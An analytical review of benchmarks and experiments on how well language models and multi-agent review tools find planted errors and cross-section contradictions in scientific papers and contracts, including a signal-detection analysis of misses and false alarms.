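In PaperAudit-Bench (Tu et al.), errors that needed evidence from more than one section were not much harder for a single model to find when it had the whole text. In one pass, GPT-5 found 64.0% of these cross-section errors and 67.7% of all errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 50.0% and 53.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the cross-section errors, finding 53.6% of them and 35.1% of all errors.

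Those scores may be too high. When the same models read each section separately, with no information about the rest of the paper, they found 46% to 61% of the supposedly cross-section errors. Many of these errors probably left a local sign, such as an implausible number or a sentence that didn't fit. A conflict between two ordinary contract clauses may leave no such sign, so the small effect in PaperAudit-Bench may understate how much distance matters. Kensho also found that models have more trouble when the evidence comes late in a document.

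Finding the right place is only part of the job. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B just the relevant parts of each paper. Its score rose from 17.4 to 24.5, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the difficulty untouched. Errors that took more steps of reasoning were harder, while the number of places with evidence had a weaker and less consistent effect. (The scoring tolerates some missing evidence, which may hide part of that effect.)

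*Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in an easier setting. The models were told that a passage of about 90 words contained a conflict and only had to name its type. Pointing out the two conflicting claims helped with some types, but others remained difficult.

Ordinary document search helps very little, because a reviewer doesn't know in advance what to search for. Li and colleagues tried four text-search methods to pick passages for the model to read. None beat giving it the whole paper, and the best retrieved less than half of the relevant material in its top five results. This is a problem for any review tool that saves money by retrieving passages instead of reading the whole document.

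#### Missing text

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a simple form of deletion detection in *AbsenceBench* (2025). They removed pieces from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave the model both the original and the edited version, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 69.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, even though the texts averaged only about 5,000 tokens. The proposed explanation is that a language model's attention mechanism looks up tokens that are present, and a deletion leaves no token to look up.

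A conventional program that compares two files would get this task right every time. A contract reviewer usually has no complete original to compare with and has to know what such contracts contain. A language model may well have learned this from the many contracts in its training data, so a low score on AbsenceBench doesn't necessarily mean that it will overlook a missing notice period.

PaperAudit-Bench supports this with newer models. One of its error types is incomplete disclosure, such as a paper that doesn't report its computing resources or discuss risks. In one pass, GPT-5 found 60.9% of these errors, somewhat below its overall rate. When it reviewed the paper section by section with a summary of the whole, it found 82.8%, well above its overall rate of 69.6%. Conference papers follow a familiar pattern, so a model can learn which statements they usually include. GPT-5 might also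 have got credit for standard complaints that it makes about every paper. The models that planted the errors replaced passages instead of cutting them, so some papers may still have contained an inadequate statement to criticize. A missing requirement that is specific to one deal, and that no template would include, should be much harder to notice.

#### Exaggeration, outside knowledge and figures

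Exaggerated claims are also hard to find, because they often contradict nothing outright. In one pass over PaperAudit-Bench papers, GPT-5 found 78.0% of the errors in a method's logic but only 44.9% of the rhetorical exaggerations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, found a larger share of the exaggerations than of the logical errors in its single pass. Errors in the abstract were the hardest to find for every model at every depth of review.

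Some errors can't be found without outside knowledge. One ScholScan paper describes measuring bone growth with calcein, a dye that marks newly formed bone, with one day between labels. That interval is too short for a valid measurement, but the paper is consistent about it, so a reviewer who doesn't know the technique has no reason to object.

Detecting fabricated or misleading citations also depends on outside knowledge, unless the fabrication looks odd. In PaperAudit-Bench, GPT-5 flagged 65.3% of these citations in one pass and 82.2% when it read each section separately without a summary. Reading by section gave the model no new information about the literature, so the large rise suggests that in a single pass over a long paper, the model often doesn't examine each citation, even when it could recognise a bad one.

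Checking figures and tables adds the problem of getting their information into the model. Selch and colleagues collected 384 naturally occurring inconsistencies in 15 categories, the most common being mismatches between a figure and the text and conflicts within a figure. They were looking for inconsistencies involving visual material, so their sample can't show what share of all errors these make up, but it shows that human referees notice many of them. FIND doesn't cover charts and figures yet.

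Giving the model images of the pages doesn't reliably help. Li and colleagues tested nine models on both extracted text and page images, and the models scored 4.8 points higher on average with text. They argue that images are indispensable for finding errors in calculations and formulae, which text extraction tends to garble, but their results on these errors are mixed. Four models did better with images, three did better with text and two tied. GPT-5 scored 13.8 with images and 4.7 with text, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.6 with images and 10.3 with text. Users probably have to test both formats on each model.

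### What raises one model's recall

More reasoning before answering generally helps, though by very different amounts. On ScholScan's text version, the reasoning variant of Qwen3-235B scored 17.4 and the ordinary variant 1.7. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 11.4, and its V3.1 without extended reasoning scored 1.7. The reasoning variant of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored 15.3, only slightly above the ordinary variant's 13.9.

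Tu and colleagues varied how the model reads a paper. In the fast mode, it reads the whole paper once. In the standard mode, it first summarizes the paper, then reviews each section separately using that summary, which they call global memory. They also ran this mode without the summary. In the deep mode, a planner sets specific tasks for the paper and assigns them to specialist agents, with an option to retrieve more evidence. A task can span several sections. The table gives recall on all errors, then on cross-section errors.

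| Way of reading | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paper, one pass | 35.1% / 53.6% | 53.8% / 50.0% | 67.7% / 64.0% |
| By section, no summary | 45.8% / 46.4% | 55.4% / 51.4% | 65.3% / 61.2% |
| By section, with summary | 48.4% / 56.5% | 60.7% / 58.3% | 69.6% / 66.5% |
| Planned tasks for specialists | 57.3% / 65.2% | 70.3% / 64.7% | 80.6% / 73.7% |

(Claude reviewed errors planted by o4-mini and the other two reviewed errors planted by GPT-5, so the columns don't compare the models fairly.)

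Reading section by section without a summary made Claude better overall but worse on cross-section errors. It examined each part more closely but could no longer compare the parts. Adding the summary raised its score by 10.1 points on cross-section errors, more than making up for that loss, and by 2.6 points overall. GPT-5 gained less from the standard mode, perhaps because its single pass was already quite thorough. Even with the summary, it scored only about two points higher than when it read the paper once.

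As with OpenAIReview's running summary, the gain depends on what the summary contains. A summary is likely to include the main results of a machine-learning paper but might omit a routine contract clause.

The deep mode had the highest recall for all three models, 9 to 11 points above the standard mode. Its planned tasks are somewhat like a checklist written for the particular paper, but the mode also adds specialists, possible retrieval and more computing, so the gain can't be attributed to those tasks alone. The recall figures don't account for false alarms. Tu and colleagues warn that the deep mode can report borderline issues as errors, and some of its extra recall may come from reporting more issues.

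Several passes can help if the later ones don't repeat the first. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model list inconsistent sentences, deleted those sentences from the document and asked again, until it listed none. A last call then went through all the listed sentences and kept those it still classified as inconsistent. This was arguably the best of the methods they compared at picking out the right sentences, but it had no clear advantage in deciding whether a document contained an inconsistency. The documents averaged fewer than 40 sentences, and the models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, are now old.

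Deleting flagged sentences can also hide defects that span sections. In the example contract, if the model flags the indemnity cap for an unrelated reason in the first pass, the second-pass text has the data-breach exception but not the cap, so the model can't find the contradiction between them. Keeping the document intact and giving the model a list of what it has already reported would avoid this.

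Kensho's researchers ran models on late drafts of their own paper. The models found several inconsistencies, including a wrong test-set size and a computing time that didn't match the time per document. Even after multiple runs with multiple models, the researchers found another inconsistency by hand. A table in the appendix had its columns in the wrong order and contradicted the results in the main text.

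Training can also raise recall. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on planted errors and tested it on single sections from other papers. Its recall rose from 40.5% to 56.6% and its precision from 38.5% to 63.1%. Its combined score was higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found more errors but also raised many more findings that matched nothing in the answer key. However, the test errors came mainly from two models that had also produced training errors. The small model may have partly learned what planted errors look like, which would not help it find natural ones.

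### Human reviewers on planted errors

Human reviewers also miss many errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues tested about 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ, using papers with nine major planted errors each (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). In the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%. Training made little difference.

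This 29% and GPT-5.5's 76% on FIND measure different things, so they don't show that models are far ahead of human reviewers. The BMJ reviewers were looking for flaws in the design and analysis of medical trials, while many of FIND's errors are numbers that don't agree. The reviewers also had to judge a paper as a whole, whereas the models were told to list errors. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to keep looking for the other six. If asking GPT-4 for a review instead of a list of errors lowered its performance, it may lower people's too.

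Human readers also seem to have trouble with distant contradictions. Tan and colleagues cite psychology experiments from the early 1990s in which people struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, particularly when the conflicting statements were far apart. Time also matters. Experts told Kensho that checking only the tables in a company's annual report takes about four hours, and that a large team can spend weeks checking the whole report. Such a team would surely find more than 29% of planted errors, but an unpaid reviewer of a journal article is unlikely to spend that much time.

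## Splitting a document among agents

A model that has the whole document still misses some contradictions, and splitting the document can send the conflicting passages to different agents. An experiment on contracts and specifications shows how much this can reduce recall. But in a benchmark of review tools for scientific papers, some ways of reading a paper in parts did better than a single pass over the whole.

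### One agent against five

Fukui used four documents: an investment fund's prospectus, a software licence, a specification for a clinical platform and another for cloud infrastructure. Each had four planted defects that spanned sections, 16 in all. The indemnity cap and the data-breach exception come from the licence. The licence also sends all disputes to arbitration in one section, but sends disputes about termination to the Tokyo District Court in another.

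Ten model configurations reviewed the documents. Five were Anthropic models, with Claude Opus 4.7 counted twice, with and without extended reasoning. In the single-agent arrangement, one instance of the model read the whole document and wrote a review. In the split arrangement, five workers running the same model each reviewed a fixed set of sections, and a later step combined their reviews. Each configuration did about 40 runs per arrangement, ten on each document, so each recall figure is based on about 160 chances to report a defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the reports using the answer key. It gave credit only if a report showed that the two sections conflict, not if it only criticised one of them.

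Fukui measures the damage as the share of single-agent recall that disappears:

loss = 1 − (split recall ÷ single-agent recall)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 79.4% of the defects when working alone and 5.6% when the document was split among agents, a relative loss of about 93%.

| Model | Missed by one agent | Missed by five workers | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
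| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.4% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 94.4% | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 22.5% | 86.2% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 23.1% | 73.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.3 is an outlier because it found only seven defects in 160 chances when it had the whole document, so splitting the document could barely lower its recall. The other nine configurations found between 61.9% and 79.4% of defects alone, and all of them lost about two thirds or more of that recall when the document was split. Extended reasoning made no difference to Opus 4.7 as a single reader, but it nearly doubled the model's recall on the split document, from 13.8% to 26.2%.

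### What the partition predicts by itself

Simple counting predicts most of this loss. Suppose a worker that has both sections finds a conflict as often as the single agent does, and a worker that has only one of them never finds it. Then

split recall = single-agent recall × share of defects with both sections in one worker's part

In the eight-section division described earlier, the five workers get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2 sections. Eight sections form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, and only three of those pairs (1–2, 3–4 and 7–8) stay with one worker. If the defects fell on pairs at random, about 11% of them would have both sides assigned to the same worker. A model that finds 79% of the defects when working alone would then find about 8% when the document is split.

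But the three surviving pairs are all adjacent sections, and Fukui planted the defects in sections that are far apart. If no worker has both sides of any defect, the predicted recall is zero.

In the experiment, split recall for the nine working configurations ranged from 0% to 26.2%. Seven of the nine were at 5.6% or below, which lies between the two predictions. For those seven, splitting the document is enough to explain the loss, without supposing that working in a group made the agents worse readers. The result is also less surprising than it looks in the table, because the design almost guarantees a recall near zero.

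The formula gives the same proportional loss for every model, 89% with randomly placed defects. So Fukui's argument that better models won't solve the problem is sound, as long as the partition is strict. The two Opus 4.7 results, 13.8% and 26.2%, are harder to explain because both are higher than the formula allows. A worker may have described its clause in enough detail for the merging step to detect the conflict, or it may have had information from outside its own sections. Opus 4.7 may also have been credited with some defects it didn't really find, since with reasoning it also asserted defects in 9.4% of the checks on clean controls.

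Using fewer workers keeps more pairs of sections together, but even two workers with four sections each separate 16 of the 28 pairs (57%).

### The wrong labels and the re-run

Before submitting the paper, Fukui checked the software and found that the workers had received the wrong section labels. The labels came from an earlier experiment and named the sections of a generic technical specification, so a worker on the fund prospectus could be told to review a section that the prospectus didn't have. An earlier check had confirmed that runs completed properly but hadn't compared the labels with the documents.

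This could have caused the loss by itself, since a worker with meaningless instructions might review very little. Fukui first looked for evidence of that in the existing runs. Workers had pointed out the mismatch in 38 runs but not in another 82, and they missed all four defects about equally often in both groups. Fukui acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because all the runs had the wrong labels.

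After registering how to interpret the result, Fukui reran the experiment with corrected labels and assigned the two sides of each defect to different workers. The re-run used Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning on two documents: the prospectus, where workers had noticed the mismatch most often, and the clinical specification, where they had noticed it least often. The single agent found 70 of 80 defects (87.5%) and the split workers found 12 of 80 (15.0%). The loss was 82.9%, almost the same as this model's 82.3% loss in the main experiment.

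The wrong labels therefore don't explain the loss, at least for this model and these two documents. Fukui's p-value, about 2 × 10⁻²¹, is far too small, because the 80 checks cover the same eight defects ten times each and so aren't independent. But even with only eight defects, a drop of more than 70 percentage points is hard to explain by chance.

Split recall was 5% on the prospectus and 25% on the clinical specification. Fukui attributes the difference to the corrected assignment, which can give one worker both sides of some defects in the clinical specification. But Fukui also reports verifying before the run that all eight defects were split between workers, and these statements can't both be right. If one worker did get both sides of one of the four clinical defects, the formula predicts recall of 87.5% ÷ 4, or about 22%. That is close to the observed 25%, so the result would support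 the partition account fairly well. If all four were split, the account doesn't explain how the workers found a quarter of them.

### Other differences between one agent and five

The re-run deals with the labels, but the five workers also differed from the single agent in other ways. Fukui describes them as reviewing independently, without knowing that the others exist, but transcripts from two runs show agents who were evidently in a long conversation with each other. In a Grok-4 run on the licence, the closing turns are about the group's politics, including whether an absent member called Emma will speak. None of the four contradictions comes up, although Grok-4 had reported two of them when it worked alone. Agents in an Opus 4.7 run keep returning to whether the group has treated Emma fairly.

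The format seems to come from an earlier experiment, *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026). It put five agents with names and personalities, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, through 15-turn group tasks, and Emma was the coordinator in two of its three arrangements. In one, she led the group openly. In another, she edited and redistributed messages without the others knowing she was there. The third had no leader. In one task, the groups reviewed a software specification with three errors:

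- it required both processing within a second and processing once a day;
- it contained code open to a well-known kind of database attack;
- it tracked employees' behaviour by default and hid the opt-out deep in a settings menu.

Sonnet 4.5 groups found at least one error in every run under all three arrangements, so a long group conversation doesn't completely stop that model from finding defects. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse in pilot runs. Over three rounds of eight or nine runs each, the share of runs that found at least one error fell from 89% to 62% and then to 11%. Fukui suspects that the social side of the task drew the model's attention away from the text. Group work may therefore reduce recall for some models, even when each error sits inside one section.

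This experiment could not show that recall on cross-section defects collapses when a group replaces a single agent, because every run had five agents and each of the three errors was inside one section. In the later paper, Fukui cites it as having established the collapse, but the only evidence for that comes from the later experiment.

It is also unclear whether the partition limited what the workers could read or only what they were supposed to review. In answer to a side question, one Opus 4.7 agent compared sections 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11 of the licence. A worker with only one or two sections could not do that from its own part, so the agent must have learned about the rest from the other agents or had more of the document than the design suggests. If the workers had the whole text and kept to their own sections because the prompt told them to, a developer could recover some of the lost recall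 by changing the prompt.

Report length may also have affected the results. Fukui cut every report to 8,000 characters, roughly 1,300 words, before the judge read it. A report merged from five reviews could easily be longer than one agent's review, and any defect described after the cut would count as missed. Fukui lists the cut as a limitation but doesn't estimate its effect.

A better control would put five agents in the same conversation and give each of them the whole document. If their recall also fell to 5%, the conversation would be the cause of the loss, and if it stayed near 79%, the cause would be the partition. Fukui reports no such group. Two intermediate conditions, O1 and O3, varied the number of workers and how their reviews were combined, but the paper gives no recall for either and refers readers to the released data. Those results might show whether the loss grows with the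 number of workers, as the counting argument implies, but as Fukui describes the conditions, they wouldn't show whether the partition or the conversation caused it.

A strict partition must lower recall on these defects. It is still unclear how much of the loss in Fukui's table comes from this effect and how much comes from the conversation, the instructions or the cut.

### Review tools that read in parts

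Nguyen and colleagues tested complete review tools, including two that read a paper in parts in very different ways. They started with 74 papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. A program found passages that could hold an error, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote altered versions of some of them. It produced four kinds of error:

- surface errors, such as a wrong sign or number in an equation;
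- false claims;
- faulty reasoning in proofs;
- errors in experimental design or interpretation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then went through a checklist for each edit and rejected those that looked like typos or didn't contradict anything. This left 3,365 errors, with a median of 46 per paper.

In the audit mentioned earlier, one researcher manually checked this set and judged 33 of 40 errors valid. Of the other seven, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Some of the bad edits replaced only part of a number, leaving an expression such as 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶. Others were claims that nothing specific in the paper contradicted.

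A tool got credit for an error only if it quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong with it. The table shows recall on 24 of the papers, which all the models reviewed. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run *coarse* with the two most expensive models.

| Model | Single prompt | *coarse* | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | not run | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | not run | 68.1% |
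| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 20.7% | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 12.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 18.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 12.3% | 33.0% |

Reviewer3, a commercial tool that doesn't disclose its model, found 26.5%.

OpenAIReview, which goes through a paper passage by passage with a running summary, had higher recall than the single prompt with every model. *coarse*, which runs section agents in parallel and then filters their comments, had lower recall than the single prompt with every model that Nguyen and colleagues tried, so reading in parts doesn't always raise recall. The model mattered more than the tool, since GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found more errors than any of the four cheaper models with OpenAIReview.

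OpenAIReview, the winning tool, comes from Chenhao Tan's group, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute, and Tan also co-wrote the benchmark. That doesn't invalidate the results, but an independent test would help. Mathematics was an exception to OpenAIReview's lead. With GPT-5.5, the single prompt found 79.3% of the errors in three mathematics papers and OpenAIReview found 62.1%.

The test also doesn't measure precision, because the original papers may contain other errors and nobody checked the remaining comments. On a separate set of weaker conference papers, GPT-5.5 wrote about 22 comments per paper in OpenAIReview and seven with the single prompt. OpenAIReview therefore produced about three times as many comments, but its recall on the planted errors was only 1.2 times as high. When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, users voted on only 2.5% of the comments,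 with 407 votes for and 283 against. A model sorted the rejected comments and classed 38.5% of them as false alarms.

### Splitting, shared context or filtering

OpenAIReview reviews a paper passage by passage, but each call includes much more than one passage. A passage has up to about 8,000 characters, and each call also includes the five passages before it and the two after it. A call can therefore include about 64,000 characters, which is most of a short paper. Calls have to rely on the summary alone for an early definition or clause only in longer documents.

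With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview beat the single prompt by 18 points on experimental errors, 16 on false claims and 10 on faulty reasoning, but by only 1.5 on surface errors. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a sign that the summary helps the model find errors when the relevant context is further away in the document.

The results for the four cheaper models don't fit this explanation so well. The next table adds up the errors that these models found in all 74 papers. The three tools faced nearly the same total, about 9,300 chances each. (Counts are safer here than the published percentages by type, whose denominators add up to less than the total.)

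| Type of error | *coarse* | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 420 | 825 | 1,314 |
| False claim | 528 | 949 | 1,672 |
| Faulty reasoning | 39 | 43 | 80 |
| Experimental | 499 | 725 | 1,148 |
| All | 1,486 | 2,542 | 4,214 |

OpenAIReview found 59% more surface errors and 58% more experimental errors than the single prompt. Context from distant sections shouldn't help much with finding a wrong sign in an equation, so much of the gain for these models probably came from reading each passage more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better on PaperAudit-Bench when it read section by section, even without a summary, which is consistent with this explanation.

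*coarse* fell furthest behind where its section agents should have had the least trouble. It found about half as many surface errors as the single prompt, but 69% as many experimental errors and nearly as many reasoning errors. If the lack of shared context were its main problem, the surface errors should have suffered least. (This argument isn't airtight. The checklist kept a surface error only if it disagreed with how the same quantity appeared elsewhere, so some of them did require a second passage.)

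*coarse* also combines section agents with agents that read the whole paper. According to its documentation, version 1.2.2 has three "judges" with different personas read the full paper before the section agents start. Version 1.4.1 has one overview agent instead, and a pass that can check whether the discussion section follows from the results. But the overview produces only four to six broad comments, and a reader looking for broad weaknesses in the whole text may well miss a small contradiction.

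Filtering could explain the missed surface errors, since an editor choosing the most important comments would probably drop a wrong sign before a broken argument. Nguyen and colleagues also favour this explanation, and say that *coarse* and Reviewer3 return only their five to ten most important comments. If a paper has about 15 errors from one family, which is the average, a report with seven comments that each cover one error can't exceed 47% recall.

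However, their own figures raise doubts about that limit. On conference papers without planted errors, *coarse* averaged 18.1 comments with DeepSeek and 14.7 with Qwen, and its documentation gives a range of 15 to 25. On the altered papers, it wrote only 13% of the three tools' comments, compared with 69% from OpenAIReview. The section agents may have found less in the altered papers, or the filter may have removed much more of what they found.

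The scoring may also have favoured OpenAIReview. Nguyen and colleagues used OpenAIReview's comments from before the merging step, which removes about 20% to 30% of them, while the comments from *coarse* had presumably passed its filter.

A short report can still be useful to a busy author, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that recall may undervalue tools that prioritise. They also tested which paper got more comments in pairs of stronger and weaker conference papers. Reviewer3 gave more comments to the weaker paper in 80% of pairs, the same as the single prompt with its best model, and *coarse* did so in 66%. The argument that recall undervalues the tool is therefore stronger for Reviewer3 than for *coarse*, although counting comments may be unfair to a tool designed to keep its reports short.

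Filtering probably explains much of *coarse*'s poor result, and closer reading much of OpenAIReview's good one. The benchmark can't isolate either effect because the tools differ in too many ways. Scoring the comments from *coarse* before and after its filter would show how many correct findings the filter removes, and running OpenAIReview without the summary would show how much the summary adds.

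### Letting one agent compare the passages

All the remedies are meant to show both sides of a contradiction to the same agent. The table compares several ways to do this for a document with eight equal sections. It gives the number of pairs of sections that at least one agent can compare directly, and the average number of times the agents read each section.

| Arrangement | Pairs covered, out of 28 | Readings per section |
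|---|---|---|
| Five workers (2, 2, 1, 1 and 2 sections) | 3 | 1 |
| One worker for each pair of neighbouring sections | 7 | 1.75 |
| Two workers with four sections each | 12 | 1 |
| One worker for each pair of the five parts | 28 | 4 |
| One worker for each pair of sections | 28 | 7 |
| One reader of the whole document | 28 | 1 |

Long texts are often split into overlapping parts. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), a study of prompting on long legal documents, adds an extra chunk at every boundary, made up of the end of one chunk and the beginning of the next. This keeps together a sentence or clause that the boundary had cut in two, but it doesn't help when a cap is in section 3 and its exception is in section 7.

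Comparing every pair of sections would catch that conflict, but in a document with n sections the agents would have to read each section n − 1 times. False alarms also accumulate. If each of 28 comparisons has an independent 5% chance of reporting a conflict that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. Pairwise comparison can still miss a contradiction that appears only when three clauses are read together. *coarse* applies this idea to only one pair of sections that often disagree, the results and the discussion.

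A version that needs less computation has each worker list the things that other sections might contradict, such as amounts, deadlines, definitions and exceptions, with their section numbers. One agent then compares the lists. Some systems for answering questions about long texts do something similar. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes one, LLM×MapReduce, whose workers return structured information because one chunk may depend on or contradict another. For the licence, the entries "indemnity capped at 200%, section 3" and "data breaches uncapped, section 7" would be enough to reveal the conflict, but the workers have to list both before they know that they matter.

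A running summary has the same weakness. OpenAIReview prompts the model to leave proof details and experimental results out of the summary. That might contribute to its poor result in mathematics, although three papers are too few to tell. A summary for contracts would need different instructions that prioritize caps and exceptions.

Running summaries also make reviewing slower and more expensive. *PARSER* (2026) explains that each update to a running memory needs the previous one, so the system has to go through the chunks in order. Reviewing 74 conference papers with each of two expensive models cost $177 with OpenAIReview and $27 with the single prompt, or about $1.20 and $0.18 per review. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether several single-prompt reviews for the same money would find as many errors.

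The simplest remedy is to give one agent the whole document, which also requires the least reading of any arrangement that covers every pair. *ChunkRank* (2026) compares this directly with splitting the document, though on answering questions rather than finding defects. Claude Haiku 4.5 either received the whole document in one call or worked through it in chunks, with the first answer it found counting as the result. On two sets of questions whose answers lay in one place, it scored 36.0 and 59.0 with chunks and 35.0 and 57.0 with the whole document, effectively a tie. On questions that required combining facts from different places, it scored 34.6 with chunks and 55.1 with the whole document. Working in chunks used about 2% more input.

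That is a loss of 37%, much smaller than in Fukui's experiment. Readers who are given a question know what to look for, whereas a worker reviewing section 3 doesn't know that section 7 makes its cap important. The loss could therefore be larger for defect-finding, but the pattern is the same. Splitting the text did no harm unless the task needed more than one passage, in which case it did a lot.

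Documents that don't fit in a model's context window still have to be split. For those that do fit, a developer can keep the section workers, which read more closely, and add one agent that reads the whole document and looks only for contradictions. This roughly doubles the amount of reading. In Fukui's experiment, a single reader of the whole document found between 62% and 79% of the cross-section defects, depending on which of the nine working configurations was used. A combined report should do about as well if the merging step keeps that reader's findings.

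## Misses, false alarms and the threshold for reporting

A reviewer that reports every pair of sections as a conflict would never miss a conflict, but its report would be useless. Ranking reviewers by recall alone would still put it first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30, but the paper gives no count of false positives. The best system may be better at recognising errors, or it may just report more uncertain cases.

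Accuracy can hide the same difference. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool, and both had an accuracy of about 0.65. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The first needs to call the tool more often and the second less often.

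### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two qualities. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence for a defect, and that the reviewer reports a defect when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sound text can also produce some evidence, because two compatible clauses may look odd together. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

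d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is recall, and the false-alarm rate is the share of checks on clean controls in which the reviewer reports a defect. The function z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

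Sensitivity, d', measures how different defective and sound cases look to the reviewer. When d' is zero, the reviewer reports defects equally often in both. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before it reports a defect, and a negative c means it reports readily. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms but doesn't change d'.

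Fukui calculated both numbers for the contracts and specifications split among five workers. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, he added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions found | 9 of 160 | 42 of 160 |
| Corrected hit rate | 9.5 ÷ 161 = 0.059 | 42.5 ÷ 161 = 0.264 |
| z(hit rate) | −1.56 | −0.63 |
| False alarms | 1 of 96 | 9 of 96 |
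| Corrected false-alarm rate | 1.5 ÷ 97 = 0.015 | 9.5 ÷ 97 = 0.098 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −2.16 | −1.29 |
| d' | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| c | 1.86 | 0.96 |

(The last two rows use unrounded values.) Opus 4.7 found more than four times as many contradictions as Sonnet 4.5, but its sensitivity is only slightly higher. Under the theory, Sonnet 4.5 would have found about 24% of the contradictions if it had lowered its threshold until it raised false alarms as often as Opus 4.7, which found 26%.

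In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the threshold changed while the evidence stayed the same. Five models had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, and the text always included the customer review that exposed a bad one. Some recommendations also came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked them. The models wrongly rejected 39% of the good recommendations when there was no account and 60% when they saw the most elaborate one. They caught at least 99% of the bad ones in both cases. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because the models became more willing to reject, as shown by the fall in c, which measures the threshold, from −0.94 to −1.58. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad, measured by d', did not decline and went from 2.42 to 2.68.

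These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for sound and defective cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version for unequal spreads, in which s is the spread for sound cases divided by the spread for defective ones:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [s × z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)]

If s were 0.8, Sonnet 4.5 would score 1.00 and Opus 4.7 would score 0.87, reversing their order. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate per model aren't enough to estimate s, so the small difference in d' between the two models means very little.

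Criteria from different tests aren't comparable either. Dong and colleagues explain that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the test's mix of examples. So the positive values for the contracts and the negative ones for the restaurants can't show which set of models was more cautious.

### Do newer Anthropic models report more readily?

Fukui believes that successive Anthropic models report defects more and more readily. The false alarms come from 24 runs per model on clean documents, with four checks per run.

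| Model, with the document split | Hits, of 160 | False alarms, of 96 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 0.59 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 4 | 0.12 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 22 | 6 | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 42 | 9 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0.55 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 3 | −0.36 | 1.98 |
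| Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, each | 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 2.65 |

Across the five Anthropic configurations, misses fall and false alarms rise, and Fukui attributes both to a single lower threshold for reporting. These configurations raised 21 false alarms in 480 checks, against 3 in 480 for the other providers. He interprets the pattern as a side effect of stronger alignment training, which trains a model to behave as its developer intends. He calls it "iatrogenic", the medical term for harm caused by treatment, but says that the word describes a pattern and that he hasn't isolated the training step responsible.

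The experiment has no measure of alignment strength, only the order of the models. Newer models differ in many other ways, including general ability, and the series mixes the Sonnet and Opus lines. Its last two points are the same model with reasoning off and on, so alignment training can't explain the final fall in the criterion. The criterion also rises once, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

The trend is much weaker without the reasoning-on configuration. Across the five configurations, Fukui counts 1, 1, 3, 4 and 6 runs with at least one false alarm, out of 24 each, and gets a p-value of 0.011. Without the last of these, the same test gives about 0.085. Even that result depends on treating the runs as independent, although they repeat the same four documents.

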